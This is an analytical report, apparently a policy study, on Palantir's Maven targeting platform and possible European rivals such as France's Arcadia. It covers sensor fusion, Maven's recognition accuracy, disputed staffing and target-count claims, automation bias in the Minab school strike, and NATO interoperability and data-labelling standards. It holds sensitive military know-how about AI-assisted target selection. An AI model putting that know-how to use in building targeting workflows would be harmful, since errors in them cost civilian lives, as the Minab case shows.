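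People have to fix wrong matches. Thales wants operators to be able to join two tracks into one, split a track in two and correct a unit's type. The system has to keep those corrections, or when new data arrives it may again merge two trucks that an operator has separated.

Opponents will try to cause these errors. Thales mentions inflatable dummies and false information planted where the other side will collect it. Using several kinds of sensor helps, since a dummy that looks real in a photograph may look wrong on radar. It helps much less if the planted information reaches headquarters through four channels that all trace back to one source.

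Jamming and bad weather can also break links. Liu and colleagues simulated the loss of a ferry's transponder signal. When their software simply switched to radar, the ferry jumped 210 metres on the map. Blending the radar with a forecast from the earlier track reduced the jump to 23 metres, and the average error during the gap fell from 144 metres to 38. However, part of the smooth line on the map is then a forecast, and staff need to know which part. Castanedo notes that sending all raw data to one central place gives the best result in theory, provided that the matching is correct and transmission delays don't matter. He adds that real systems usually don't meet those conditions, so some of the processing may have to happen closer to the sensors.

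All of these faults are easier to repair if the software records where each piece of data came from and what happened to it. Thales and others call this data lineage. If an analyst discovers that a satellite image has the wrong date, she can use the record to find every symbol that relied on it. Without the record, she could delete the image but leave the errors it caused on the map.

### Dozens of old databases

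The mathematics needs little computing power. Liu and colleagues ran the shipboard version of their system on a computer with an Intel desktop processor, a consumer graphics card and 16 gigabytes of memory. A Kalman filter, a method from 1960 that combines each new report with a forecast from earlier ones, reduced the ferry's position error to 78 metres, close to the 70 metres their own system achieved. Matching reports in crowded places remains difficult, but a European company could start with published methods and hire people who know them.

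Ship-tracking data is also easier to combine than army data because AIS messages follow one international standard, so a receiver that can decode one ship's messages can decode nearly any ship's. An army's maintenance records, intelligence reports and maps may sit in systems from different decades, each with its own format, owner and security rules. Sometimes only a few people remember how a system works. NATO standards for new messages don't convert the records already stored in old databases.

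Combining reports from different countries also requires permission to share them. In May, a NATO official said the 32 member countries share commercial data through exceptions and workarounds (Wentling, 2026, *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says*). Secret national data is unlikely to be easier to share. *Melting the frozen middle* (Forces News, 30 November) reported that all 32 countries have access to Maven. That doesn't mean they have put all their data into it or may see each other's.

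Colonel David of Task Force Maven told Forces News that the generals and admirals were supportive and that the problem was the "frozen middle", officers of about his own rank who would rather stick with PowerPoint. He has an interest in presenting resistance as old-fashioned, and some of those officers may have good reasons for preferring a tool they know. But information kept in slides is hard for any data platform to use.

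Judging by NATO's 15 connected systems and US Central Command's 179 data sources, which may not be comparable counts, a rival to Maven will probably need many connections before it is useful to a large headquarters. AI could reduce this work. Thales says that AI assistants can shorten the time it takes to update the software that translates between systems, although they don't fully automate it. That would probably help a newcomer more than Palantir, which already has many of its connections in place, but it wouldn't help either of them get permission to connect to a system.

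### How good is the evidence for Palantir's lead?

The strongest public statement in Maven's favour is still General Grynkewich's remark that he has found nothing else as flexible with such varied data. He is well placed to know what Maven does for his staff, but it is less clear which alternatives he has looked at, or how closely. He has also made expanding Maven a priority.

Some public evidence supports him. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems the American military used to analyse data. The number is vague, but even six would mean Maven has taken over several different jobs. Its long list of data sources and its use in a major war also suggest it can handle messy data on a scale no European system has publicly matched.

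But wide use is only indirect evidence of how well Maven combines data. There seems to be no published test in which Maven and a competitor received the same reports. Nor are there public figures for how often Maven shows one vehicle as two or merges two into one, or for how long it takes to connect an unfamiliar database. NATO has published less about Maven's matching errors than Liu and colleagues published about those from 135 minutes at sea. Secrecy explains part of this, since error rates would interest an enemy. Grynkewich is probably right that Palantir is ahead, but public information doesn't show by how much.

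### What a European system would have to show

A person familiar with Germany's shortlist told Reuters that the candidates would not match Palantir but should manage about 80 percent of what is needed within a year, The Jerusalem Post reported. That could be acceptable or nearly useless, depending on what is missing. A missing chart would be a minor problem, but without the link to the intelligence database, the map would leave out vehicles that the army already knows about.

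A convincing test would be to give the supplier an old database it has never seen and record how many people and days the supplier needs to connect it. A polished demonstration isn't enough, because the supplier can choose and clean the data beforehand. The armed forces' own staff should be able to do most of the connection work, given the German objections to letting outsiders into the national database.

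The testers could then mix stale, duplicate and false reports in with the good ones, cut some of the links, and count how many vehicles the map leaves out or shows twice. They should check that staff can trace any symbol back to its sources and undo a wrong match. NATO would also have to run Maven on the same data for France and Germany to learn whether it makes fewer mistakes than their own system.

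## Helping staff find, plan and decide

Once the truck near the bridge is on the map, staff have to work out whether it matters and what to do about it. Maven helps them with four kinds of work at this stage. The Pentagon and Palantir have described all four in public, though mostly through demonstrations rather than examples from a real war.

| Task | What enters | What comes out | Who decides |
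|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging objects | Satellite images and drone video | Labelled boxes around possible vehicles or buildings | An analyst accepts or rejects the label |
| Summarising reports | Intelligence reports and documents that staff upload | A draft summary or an answer to a question | A staff officer decides what to use |
| Drafting courses of action | A situation or possible target, with the position and limits of friendly forces | Ranked options | A commander picks one, changes it or rejects them all |
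| Reviewing possible targets | A proposed target and the information about it | An approval or a refusal | Staff check the proposal and a commander approves it |

Project Maven started by flagging objects in drone videos. Before it had formal approval, a colleague of Cukor's paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on the videos. The model could put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared, according to Kraus's review in Lawfare. According to CSIS, Maven now draws a yellow box around a possible target in live video. An analyst still has to confirm that the box contains, for example, a military truck and not a bus.

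Maven can search large collections of intelligence reports and draft summaries of them, a Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. The summaries come from language models, which Palantir added later. The Pentagon has mainly used Claude, from the American company Anthropic, but has fallen out with Anthropic and turned to other suppliers. At the busiest point of the Iran war, Maven processed about 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in a day. That shows staff were using it a lot, but not whether the summaries were right.

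In the Pentagon's demonstrations of planning with Maven, a user picks a possible target and the software compares the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft that could reach it. The user can then give the order from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says staff used to move detections by hand between the systems that Maven replaced. This was slow, but each handover gave somebody a chance to notice a mistake.

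*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the 18th Airborne Corps practised reviewing targets in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Staff identified and located possible targets, filtered out any they could not lawfully attack, and ranked the rest. Maven then helped them send a request for approval up the chain of command. Army leaders hoped that units could eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to attack. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

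Several Western armed forces require an "appropriate" level of human involvement, which leaves them wide discretion. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, adds that it remains unclear how much human oversight there was in Iran.

### How well Maven recognises objects

The only published accuracy figures for Maven seem to be old. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. These numbers come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so they describe older software and predate the Iran war.

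Maven has probably improved since then. CSIS writes that its performance has risen dramatically "by all accounts", but gives no new recognition rate. Soldiers told Probasco that they had noticed an algorithm doing worse as the weather changed and got the developers to improve it.

The published percentages also don't separate missed vehicles from mislabelled ones. If Maven misses a truck, the analyst may never look at that part of the image, but if it labels a bus as a truck, the analyst has a chance to correct it. Camouflage makes recognition harder still. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. He was talking about drones, not Maven, but camouflage can hide vehicles from both.

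Software that is right 60 percent of the time can still be useful if it helps analysts decide where to look first. It would be dangerous if they treated every box it drew as a confirmed vehicle or every unmarked patch of desert as empty.

### Twenty people instead of 2,000

Probasco's study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology is also the first source of Maven's best-known staffing claim, that about 20 people with Maven matched the 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. CSIS took this assessment from the study.

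Probasco was comparing the Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which units worked up from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets, with a cell that faced a real enemy in 2003. Satellites and communications had also improved in the 20 years between the two cells, so Maven can't account for the whole difference. She didn't say how she or the corps measured performance, and she left out operational details because Maven was in use. Her team interviewed unnamed people who had developed or used Maven and watched one exercise in June 2023.

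The two headcounts may not cover the same kind of people either. The 20 worked in the cell, while Probasco wrote that the 2003 cell "benefitted from" the 2,000, who may have included supporting staff. At least 21 companies helped build Maven for the exercises, and none of their employees are counted among the 20. Probasco's account is good evidence that a much smaller team can process targets quickly, but the ratio of one to a hundred is unreliable.

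The claim grew as others repeated it. Whitworth, the head of the American agency that analyses satellite imagery, said the corps could "match and even exceed" the 2003 cell, according to Breaking Defense. Tech Brew applied the comparison to the Iran war instead of the exercises, saying AI had "apparently" cut 2,000 analysts to about 20. Nobody seems to have published a staff count from that war.

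The version with 50 people probably started with the Financial Times. According to AIN's *NATO acquires the Palantir military AI system* (2025), the newspaper reported in April 2025 that Maven let 20 to 50 soldiers do work that had needed hundreds or even thousands. A year later, The Wald Brief's *Can Europe Escape Palantir?* described 50 analysts doing the work of 2,000 but gave no source. Somebody may have combined the top of the newspaper's range with Probasco's 2,000.

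People who worked on Maven have used quite different comparisons. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led its development at the corps, said that staff could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the people, according to Hvylya, citing The Economist. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that choosing 1,000 targets in 2003 took 50 to 100 analysts six months, which adds up to 25 to 50 years of work. He said one person did the equivalent in 2026, Rudaw reports. Chad Wahlquist, Palantir's chief architect for Maven, prefaced his own version of the 2,000 figure with "I saw stats", according to Sandboxx News.

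These statements concern different tasks, and outsiders can't check any of them. O'Callaghan's is the most useful to a European defence ministry, because he helped build Maven and had little reason to understate its abilities. He said it had improved since, but even a 90% saving would be enormous.

### A thousand targets in a day

The figure of more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours comes from US Central Command. On 1 March 2026, the second day of the war with Iran, the command released a fact sheet on the first day's operations. Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026) took the count from that fact sheet and other military statements.

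Central Command listed bombers, fighters, drones and missiles, but not Maven. It added that there were "special capabilities we can't list here!", according to Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. A few days later, anonymous sources told The Washington Post that Maven, using Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran* reproduces the opening of that report, which linked Maven to the 1,000 targets. Stanley later confirmed that American forces had used Maven in striking 13,000 targets over 38 days. The average was about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total.

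The 24 hours cover the strikes but not the selection of targets. Some sites had been in American databases for years. The Decoder nevertheless wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while the Post's sources described only "hundreds".

It is also unclear how many targets the United States could have struck without Maven. CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before, but doesn't explain how it got that number. According to Rudaw's summary, the Post also reported that Maven could process 5,000 targets a day, up from fewer than 100 before AI. CSIS quotes an anonymous official who credited computer vision with a tenfold increase in speed and language models with another fivefold. Together these make a fiftyfold increase, which would raise 100 targets a day to 5,000, so the two accounts may be the same estimate.

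Maven very likely helped. RUSI writes that the United States had never carried out precision strikes at such a rate in its modern history. But Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance. A count of targets struck also doesn't show how many were the right ones, and American forces hit a primary school on the first day.

### The school in Minab

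Two cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts go up to 175. The mission attributed the strike to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime.

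The building had once belonged to a military base. According to The New York Times (2026), a fence was put up between it and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images showed a painted sports field and public entrances. Yet the Defense Intelligence Agency data that Central Command received still labelled the building a military target. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reported that people familiar with the strike also told The Washington Post the building was on an American target list.

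One analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database. That detail comes from a Bloomberg investigation, as retold in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration. The Decoder relays a similar account from the Los Angeles Times, so the detail doesn't depend on the newsletter alone. A data platform should close this kind of gap between old databases.

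Bloomberg's sources, who had taken part in an unreleased Pentagon review, described further failures. Maven's recommended targets for the first day had included the school. Lists of proposed targets took minutes to prepare instead of hours, and some staff at Central Command trusted Maven too much. Some had apparently expected it to flag outdated intelligence, but it didn't do so for the school. The command's team of specialists in preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such specialist looked at the site before the strike.

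In July, CNN's sources had given a somewhat different account. They said officers, for the sake of "expediency", had repeatedly ignored warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained such alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, it is odd that some staff were waiting for a warning from Maven. The alerts may have been in another program, or so general that people had stopped paying attention to them, but only the full review could settle this.

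Headlines such as International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike That Killed 123 Iranian* (2026) go too far, because the Pentagon has published no conclusion and reliance on AI was only one of the failures Bloomberg reported. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officials also told The New York Times that "human error in wartime" was more likely than a fault in new technology. On the evidence so far, the wrong label was a human failure that began years before the war, and the hurried use of Maven made it less likely that anyone would catch it.

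Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had been at fault. That is a reasonable answer to who mislabelled the school. But after the strike the company added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence on a target and flags inconsistencies that people have missed. Palantir evidently thinks its software can help find bad data, even if it doesn't accept responsibility for doing so.

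The Pentagon has withheld its own findings. Members of Congress demanded their release in July, as reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The findings had still not appeared on 26 November, when Newsweek published *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision, but that was his own assessment. Public knowledge of Maven's part in the strike therefore comes almost entirely from anonymous sources.

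### Why faster is not the same as right

A reviewer can check in a minute that a building's coordinates match the database. Checking whether the database is still correct takes longer, because someone has to look for a newer image or call a colleague who knows the area. Staff are likely to skip the second check when time is short.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 of 1,000 proposed targets have outdated records. A careful review that catches eight of them leaves two mistakes, while a hurried review that catches only four leaves six. A faster process can therefore lead to more wrong strikes even when the software adds no errors of its own. Choosing more targets from the same database would also increase the number of mistakes, even if the review were just as careful.

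People also tend to accept what a machine suggests, a habit known as automation bias. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House warned that approving targets could become "a mere formality", Klare reports. Military officials quoted by The Wall Street Journal called it "The computer said to do this", according to The Decoder. Having a person make the final decision helps only if that person has the time and information to disagree.

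Even a correctly identified target may not be worth attacking. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

Stanley replies that people made deadly mistakes long before AI, and that people and machines checking each other could make fewer. The Minab case partly supports him. A satellite image from 2018 already showed a playground and a football pitch, according to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg. Software can compare old and new images for such changes, although Semafor's experts didn't know whether anyone had asked for this. A platform that brought together the analyst's note, the newer image and the old label might well have saved the school.

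Someone would still have had to act on the warning, and CNN's sources said officers had ignored such warnings. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must also know when to question a machine's recommendation. Palantir's new function is a sensible idea, but there seem to be no public results on how many errors it catches or false alarms it produces. A European system would face the same problem if its users gave it old data and too little time.

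### Berthier and the French link to artillery

The French army has developed its own language model for staff officers, named Berthier after Napoleon's chief of staff, as part of its work on AI for command and control. General Patrick Justel, the army's deputy chief of staff, said in June 2026 that officers use it to condense information, retrieve operational data and help draft proposed courses of action, but that commanders still make the decisions. His comments appeared in a C4ISRNET article that Argentina's defence university (UNDEF) republished as *Francia pondrá a prueba su propio sistema de mando*.

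Berthier therefore helps with two of the tasks in the table, summarising and planning. Nothing in Justel's description suggests that the system recognises vehicles in images or proposes targets. The French army doesn't seem to have published any test of how often Berthier's summaries leave out something important, but the Pentagon hasn't done so for Maven's either.

A separate French project is meant to connect sensors to weapons. General Olivier Coquet, who heads the army's technical section, calls it a "kill web". The army will build it first around Atlas, the artillery system that Thales supplies, and it will become part of Arcadia. Coquet told reporters he wanted it "as quickly as possible" so that units could decide and fire faster (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France prepares Ukraine-inspired ‘kill web’ for battlefield awareness*).

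Coquet compared the project with Ukraine's Delta system, which connects drones, satellites, artillery and command posts so that a unit can often respond to a report in more than one way. In a traditional chain, a drone's report might have to pass through a fixed series of headquarters before reaching a particular battery. With Delta, other units can also see the report, and whichever is best placed can respond. A network like this also keeps working more easily if the enemy destroys one headquarters.

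His comparison describes a system that France wants but does not yet have. Ukraine has developed Delta during a full-scale war, while Coquet said only that work on the French version was under way. He also did not say who would approve each shot once the connection is faster. That matters at least as much as the technology, because outdated reports would also reach French guns faster.

France seems weakest at finding targets. In May 2026 a military engineer told The Wald Brief that Artemis, the older data-processing programme on which Arcadia builds, "does not yet perform target designation", although he thought the necessary pieces were in place. A senior defence-innovation official was more cautious, saying that France had "some layers", such as data fusion, mapping and generative AI.

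No French official seems to have announced since then that Arcadia or Artemis can designate targets. In June, Coquet still described dynamic targeting, which means attacking targets that appear during an operation, as a capability the army intended to add. Aliyeva, in *France is testing non-US AI for military planning*, writes that Arcadia supports targeting decisions, but cites no test or official statement for that claim. France still hopes to field Arcadia in 2027.

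## Exchanging data with NATO and allied systems

Suppose the truck is heading for a bridge that a German brigade is guarding, with a French battalion on the far bank and a NATO headquarters in charge of both. The headquarters uses Maven, the French may soon use Arcadia, and the Germans will have whatever platform the Bundeswehr buys. All three need to see the truck, without it appearing as three separate trucks. This requires interoperability, the ability of different countries' systems to exchange data and use it correctly.

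### A connection, a format and a meaning

The German system first needs a working connection to NATO and allied systems, such as a cable or a radio link, and equipment that lets approved data pass between classified networks. This is the easiest part to check, because it only requires confirming that data arrives.

The systems also need a shared format. If the Germans send a truck's position as a military grid reference and the French software uses latitude and longitude, the message arrives, but the truck may be missing from the French map or appear in the wrong place.

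Differences in meaning are harder to notice, because a message can look normal and still mislead. German staff might mark a vehicle as "confirmed" when one trained observer has seen it, and French staff only when two independent sources agree. A French officer who reads the German word by French rules would trust the report too much. The two armies must also agree on who may open the report and what they may do with it. NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026) similarly says that transmitting data successfully isn't interoperability until the other side can understand the information, trust it and act on it.

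Buying the same product doesn't solve every problem of data exchange. According to the article that UNDEF republished, General Justel of the French army said that NATO's Maven and the American one have different databases and functions. Two headquarters could both run Palantir's software and still define "confirmed" differently.

### How Federated Mission Networking works

Federated Mission Networking (FMN) is NATO's framework of standards for joining national networks and command systems in one operation. It builds on lessons from the network that NATO and its partners shared in Afghanistan, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Federated Mission Networking*. The alliance's governing council approved the initiative on 30 January 2015. It aims for what NATO Allied Command Transformation (2023) calls "Day Zero" interoperability, which means that forces can work together from the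 start of an operation.

NATO describes Federated Mission Networking (FMN) as a federation whose members keep control of their own systems but comply with requirements they agreed on beforehand. It is not a product or a single permanent network. Working groups maintain the specifications and templates. When an operation begins, its commander uses them to set up a separate mission network with equipment and services that NATO and the participating countries contribute.

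Some countries bring a network with all the essential services to a mission, and others bring one that may lack a few. A "hosted user" can't provide its own network and has to work on someone else's. France or Germany would be in much the same position if its national platform couldn't join a mission network, and might have to work on NATO's Maven.

NATO's Military Committee, the alliance's senior military body, sets FMN's direction. Other bodies turn this into plans, the members carry them out, and the committee adjusts its expectations when they report back. The specifications come in numbered versions called spirals. Spiral 4 covers missions between 2025 and 2027, according to Quwa's *HAVELSAN Clears NATO FMN Spiral 4 Interoperability Tests at CWIX 2026* (2026). In June a NATO corps headquarters in Greece was already checking its systems against Spiral 5, NRDC-GR (2026) reported. Older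 versions also stay in use. American military communications staff told AFCEA they were using specifications from the second or third spiral when operations related to Ukraine began. Suppliers who advertise FMN-compliant systems should therefore say which spiral they comply with.

Federated Mission Networking (FMN) is moving slowly. Lieutenant Colonel Lubecke of Task Force Maven told AFCEA that it had been going on for a decade and was making "incremental, really hard progress", while his own team reached milestones in days or weeks. The comparison is a bit unfair, because his team connects systems to one product, whereas FMN needs dozens of governments to agree.

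The Turkish defence company HAVELSAN took 16 systems to NATO's interoperability exercise in June. Four passed tests against Spiral 4 and then entered the certification process. Quwa calls these four "certified" in places, but also writes that they have only entered the "certification pipeline", so passing the tests does not by itself mean a system is certified.

A certificate is good evidence that a system can exchange data according to one version of the specifications, but it doesn't show that the system combines reports well or that any government has agreed to share data through it. A system without a certificate may still exchange data well with the systems its engineers have connected by hand.

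### A report that an ally may only partly see

The German brigade may not want to share everything it knows about the truck. Suppose its report has three parts. All allies can see the truck's type, its position and the time it was seen. They can also see a commercial satellite image, but they are not allowed to use it to choose targets. Only Germans can see where the soldier who spotted the truck is hiding.

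If security depends on the network alone, someone has to write a second version of the report for the French and transfer it to their network. Lubecke compared this approach to a walled garden, where anyone who gets past the wall can access everything. Data-centric security instead attaches the access rules to the data.

On the German network, the author or the software labels each of the three parts with its classification and the countries that may see it. The labels follow a NATO standard, STANAG 4774 (a STANAG is a NATO standardisation agreement), so that a French system can read labels from a German one. The software then attaches each label to its part of the report under a second standard, STANAG 4778. According to NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017), partners need to attach labels consistently before they can trust each other's data. If the software attaches a label cryptographically,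 the French system can detect whether somebody has changed it on the way.

A checkpoint between the two networks compares the labels with what France may receive and withholds the soldier's hiding place. When a French officer opens the report, her system compares the remaining labels with her clearance. Isode (2026), which sells software for this, calls the check an access control decision function. The officer sees the truck and the satellite image, but if she starts preparing a list of possible targets, the system should not show her the image. Lubecke says NATO's Maven can already keep images that a country has tagged "not for targeting" out of the targeting tools, "so you can't even make the mistake anymore".

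Labels help only if people choose them well. An officer in a hurry may mark the whole report as German-only to be safe, and the French battalion then never hears about the truck. The Germans also have to trust the French system to enforce their labels. Labels also can't stop a reader from describing the report over the phone.

Data fusion makes labelling harder. Suppose Germany combines one report that it may share only with France and another that it may share only with Poland. Neither label is stricter than the other, and Isode notes that software generally can't compare two labels, only a label with a clearance. A cautious rule would show the combined estimate only to the Germans, while the French and Poles would each see only one of the two reports. Governments would need to agree on such rules before an operation, because software can't determine how much they trust each other.

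### Does Maven meet NATO's standards?

On 4 June 2026, Justel told reporters that Arcadia was designed to comply with FMN and that Maven had not integrated FMN's requirements. He said several NATO countries, including France, had raised questions about interoperability with Maven (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*).

Palantir replied that Maven was "compliant with the principles of FMN" and that the company was working with NATO towards official certification. It added that Maven had proven compliance with two NATO data-security standards, which it called "key building blocks" of FMN. Martin O'Donnell, a spokesman for SHAPE, wrote that Maven was compatible and allowed interoperability, but that countries were free to choose their own systems. Colonel David of Task Force Maven said his team was focused on securing "final certification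 across all FMN milestones".

Justel was right that Maven had not finished certification, since both Palantir and David described it as still to come. But his claim went beyond certification. If Maven does meet the two standards, it has integrated at least some of what FMN requires. It was also already exchanging data with more than ten NATO systems. Palantir's wording is weak too, because a company can follow the "principles" of a standard without meeting its specifications.

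The two standards are almost certainly STANAG 4774 and 4778. Rozouvan reported that David, in a social media post the same month, named both as standards Maven complies with. These standards cover labels and how software attaches them to data, so a system could meet both and still be unable to read the position of a French tank company.

Maven does not seem to have received its FMN certificate since then, or at least nobody has announced it. SHAPE's statement on Maven's full technical operational capability, which the Joint Warfare Centre republished in August, doesn't mention FMN. The security accreditation announced in the statement doesn't show whether Arcadia or a German platform can exchange data with Maven.

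France hasn't announced an FMN certificate for Arcadia either, so the public evidence doesn't show that Arcadia has what Justel criticised Maven for lacking. Catherine Vautrin, the armed forces minister, told the French Senate in June that Arcadia would meet NATO standards, according to TNW. The Wald Brief lists NATO compliance as an advantage that the older Artemis programme has over Maven, but names no standard, version or test.

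### Three weeks of tests in Poland

France planned to test Arcadia with allies at the Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise (CWIX), held from 8 to 26 June 2026 in Bydgoszcz, Poland. It was the largest CWIX so far, with more than 4,000 participants, over 600 systems and other capabilities, and more than 30,000 tests, according to NATO Joint Force Training Centre's *CWIX 2026. Interoperability That Delivers* (2026). NCIA (2026) counted more than 25,000 tests, but published its figure a day before the exercise ended.

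Preparations had begun months earlier, and by June technicians had laid 14 kilometres of cable to link hundreds of national and NATO systems. Some were nearly ready for use and others were experimental (UK Ministry of Defence, *CWIX 2026*, 2026). When one country detects an aircraft, for instance, the data may have to pass through several national and NATO systems before the aircraft appears on the common operational picture. The teams at CWIX test the software, data standards and procedures for this exchange. When a test fails, engineers fix the problem and run the test again, an approach the training centre calls "try-fail-fix".

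CWIX includes a large number of tests, but the organisers haven't published how many succeeded, so it is hard to tell how well the systems worked. Allied Command Transformation writes only that some capabilities performed as intended and others had problems that nobody could have found without connecting systems from dozens of countries. Conditions at CWIX are also easier than in a war, because the systems exchange data over good cables and the engineers who can repair them work side by side.

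No result for Arcadia seems to be public. Allied Command Transformation, the training centre, NCIA and the British Ministry of Defence don't mention it in their accounts of the exercise. France does not appear to have published which countries' systems connected to Arcadia, which spiral it used or how many tests it passed. It is also unclear whether Arcadia exchanged any data with Maven. NCIA used 62 of its own systems at CWIX but didn't list them.

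France may have good security reasons for not publishing its results, but HAVELSAN announced which of its products had passed, and against which spiral, without giving away anything an enemy could use. Until France does the same, other governments have little information beyond what Justel said four days before the exercise began.

### 32 interfaces or 496 connections

France and Germany can exchange data without using the same software if both follow the same standards. Each country can then build one interface and use it with every ally that has done the same. Without common standards, each pair of systems needs its own connection, and *n* systems form *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. If each of NATO's 32 members had one system, connecting them all would take 496 connections instead of 32 interfaces. In practice, armies have more than one system and don't need to connect every pair, but the work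 still grows much faster than the number of countries.

The work also continues after the connections are finished. If Germany changed its data format, its engineers might have to update and retest its connections with 31 partners. Some connections may also leave out details their builders thought unimportant. If the original source of a report is missing, a headquarters may count the same soldier's observation twice. If the label is missing, Germany will probably send less data. A country that joins late would have to build its connections during a crisis.

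Another way to avoid 496 connections is to connect every country to NATO's Maven, which would take only 32. But if those connections work only with Maven, NATO would have to rebuild them all to change supplier. The Wald Brief reported that Admiral Vandier said in May that NATO could reduce this risk by pushing companies towards interoperable systems, so that countries could switch suppliers. MCDC, a multinational military research programme, similarly recommends that countries follow NATO's standards and the FMN spirals when they modernise their command systems.

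Some custom connections will still be needed, because the standards may not cover new kinds of data until a later spiral. Lubecke's team had good reason to connect systems to Maven before they complied with the standards. A custom connection is a reasonable stopgap if somebody plans to replace it.

### Connecting Arcadia to its rivals

Palantir told Ruitenberg that it "welcomes the opportunity to integrate with Arcadia, or any other national system". The offer is in Palantir's interest, because allies have less reason to remove Maven from NATO's headquarters if it works well with their national systems. France would benefit too, since French forces will need to exchange data with those headquarters as long as NATO uses Maven. According to Justel, Britain is developing a system similar to Arcadia and is also discussing how to connect it to Maven.

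How Palantir and France build the connection matters more than the offer itself. France could reuse most of the work for a German or Dutch system if the connection uses published standards. If it relies on Palantir's own interfaces, France would need Palantir's cooperation to keep it working, and would still have some of the dependence it wants to escape.

Some French officers describe Arcadia and its predecessor, Artemis, as systems that would work alongside others. General Philippe de Montenon, who commands French land forces and operations, said Arcadia's purpose was interoperability between allied command systems, Ruitenberg reported. Colonel Bruno de San Nicola, a French expert at NATO, wrote in December 2025 that Maven and Artemis were "complementary". Working alongside Maven is a more modest aim than replacing it, and probably easier to sell to allies who have already paid for other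 software.

Exchanging data with Arcadia, the French system, may also be enough for Berlin. Internal German notes warn against letting Arcadia undermine Germany's own platform, but they also say Germany will have to share information with it, according to TNW. Otherwise, whatever Germany builds later could not work alongside Arcadia. The two governments would still have to choose a spiral, agree on what their terms mean and decide how much of each other's data they may see. Once the Bundeswehr has a platform, engineers could take it to CWIX, send a report about one truck to Arcadia and back, and check that both maps still show one truck in the right place with the right label.

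## Who holds the data and runs the software

The German brigade could keep its report about the truck on a server in its own barracks and still depend on a foreign company to keep the map running. Storing data at home is only part of national control, the fourth requirement for a European replacement. A government also needs to know who can read the data, who maintains and updates the software, which country's law applies to the supplier, and whether it could switch suppliers and keep its data and working methods.

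### Admiral Daum's objection

Vice Admiral Daum, the head of the Bundeswehr's cyber command, was worried about who could read the data. In April 2026 he told the newspaper Handelsblatt that he didn't see a contract with Palantir happening "at all at the moment". He said the Bundeswehr was interested in the software's functions for its own database, but that giving industry staff access to the national database was "simply inconceivable at the moment". Burger (2026) reported both remarks for Reuters in *Germany's military shuns Palantir for now, cyber chief tells Handelsblatt*.

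Daum said "at the moment" both times, which left him room to change his mind. He also spoke of industry staff, not American staff, so his objection, taken literally, would apply equally to engineers from Paris or Stuttgart.

Some later accounts overstated his remarks. Desmarais cites Reuters for the claim that the German military won't give contracts to any American company, but Burger's report mentions only Palantir.

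Palantir said it was disappointed and that customers can install and run its software without company staff on site, according to osna.fm's *German Military Rejects Palantir, Pivots to Domestic and European Tech*. If so, that would answer much of what Daum said. But "on site" doesn't rule out an engineer logging in remotely, and Palantir's reply doesn't cover who would repair the software. The British Ministry of Defence wrote in 2025 that only Palantir could fully support the architecture the ministry's data analysis runs on. An army might therefore be able to run the software by itself day to day but still need the company when something breaks. Neither side seems to have said whether the Bundeswehr tried Palantir's offer.

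### Where the data sits and who can read it

Inside Telecom's *France Builds Decentralized AI Mesh to Survive US CLOUD ACT Chokehold* claims that Maven sends images and drone data back to a command centre in the United States. That is doubtful for NATO's version, because NATO approved it for its own classified network and General Justel, who had every reason to mention such a flaw, said that the NATO and American versions have different databases. Still, NATO doesn't seem to have published where its Maven servers are.

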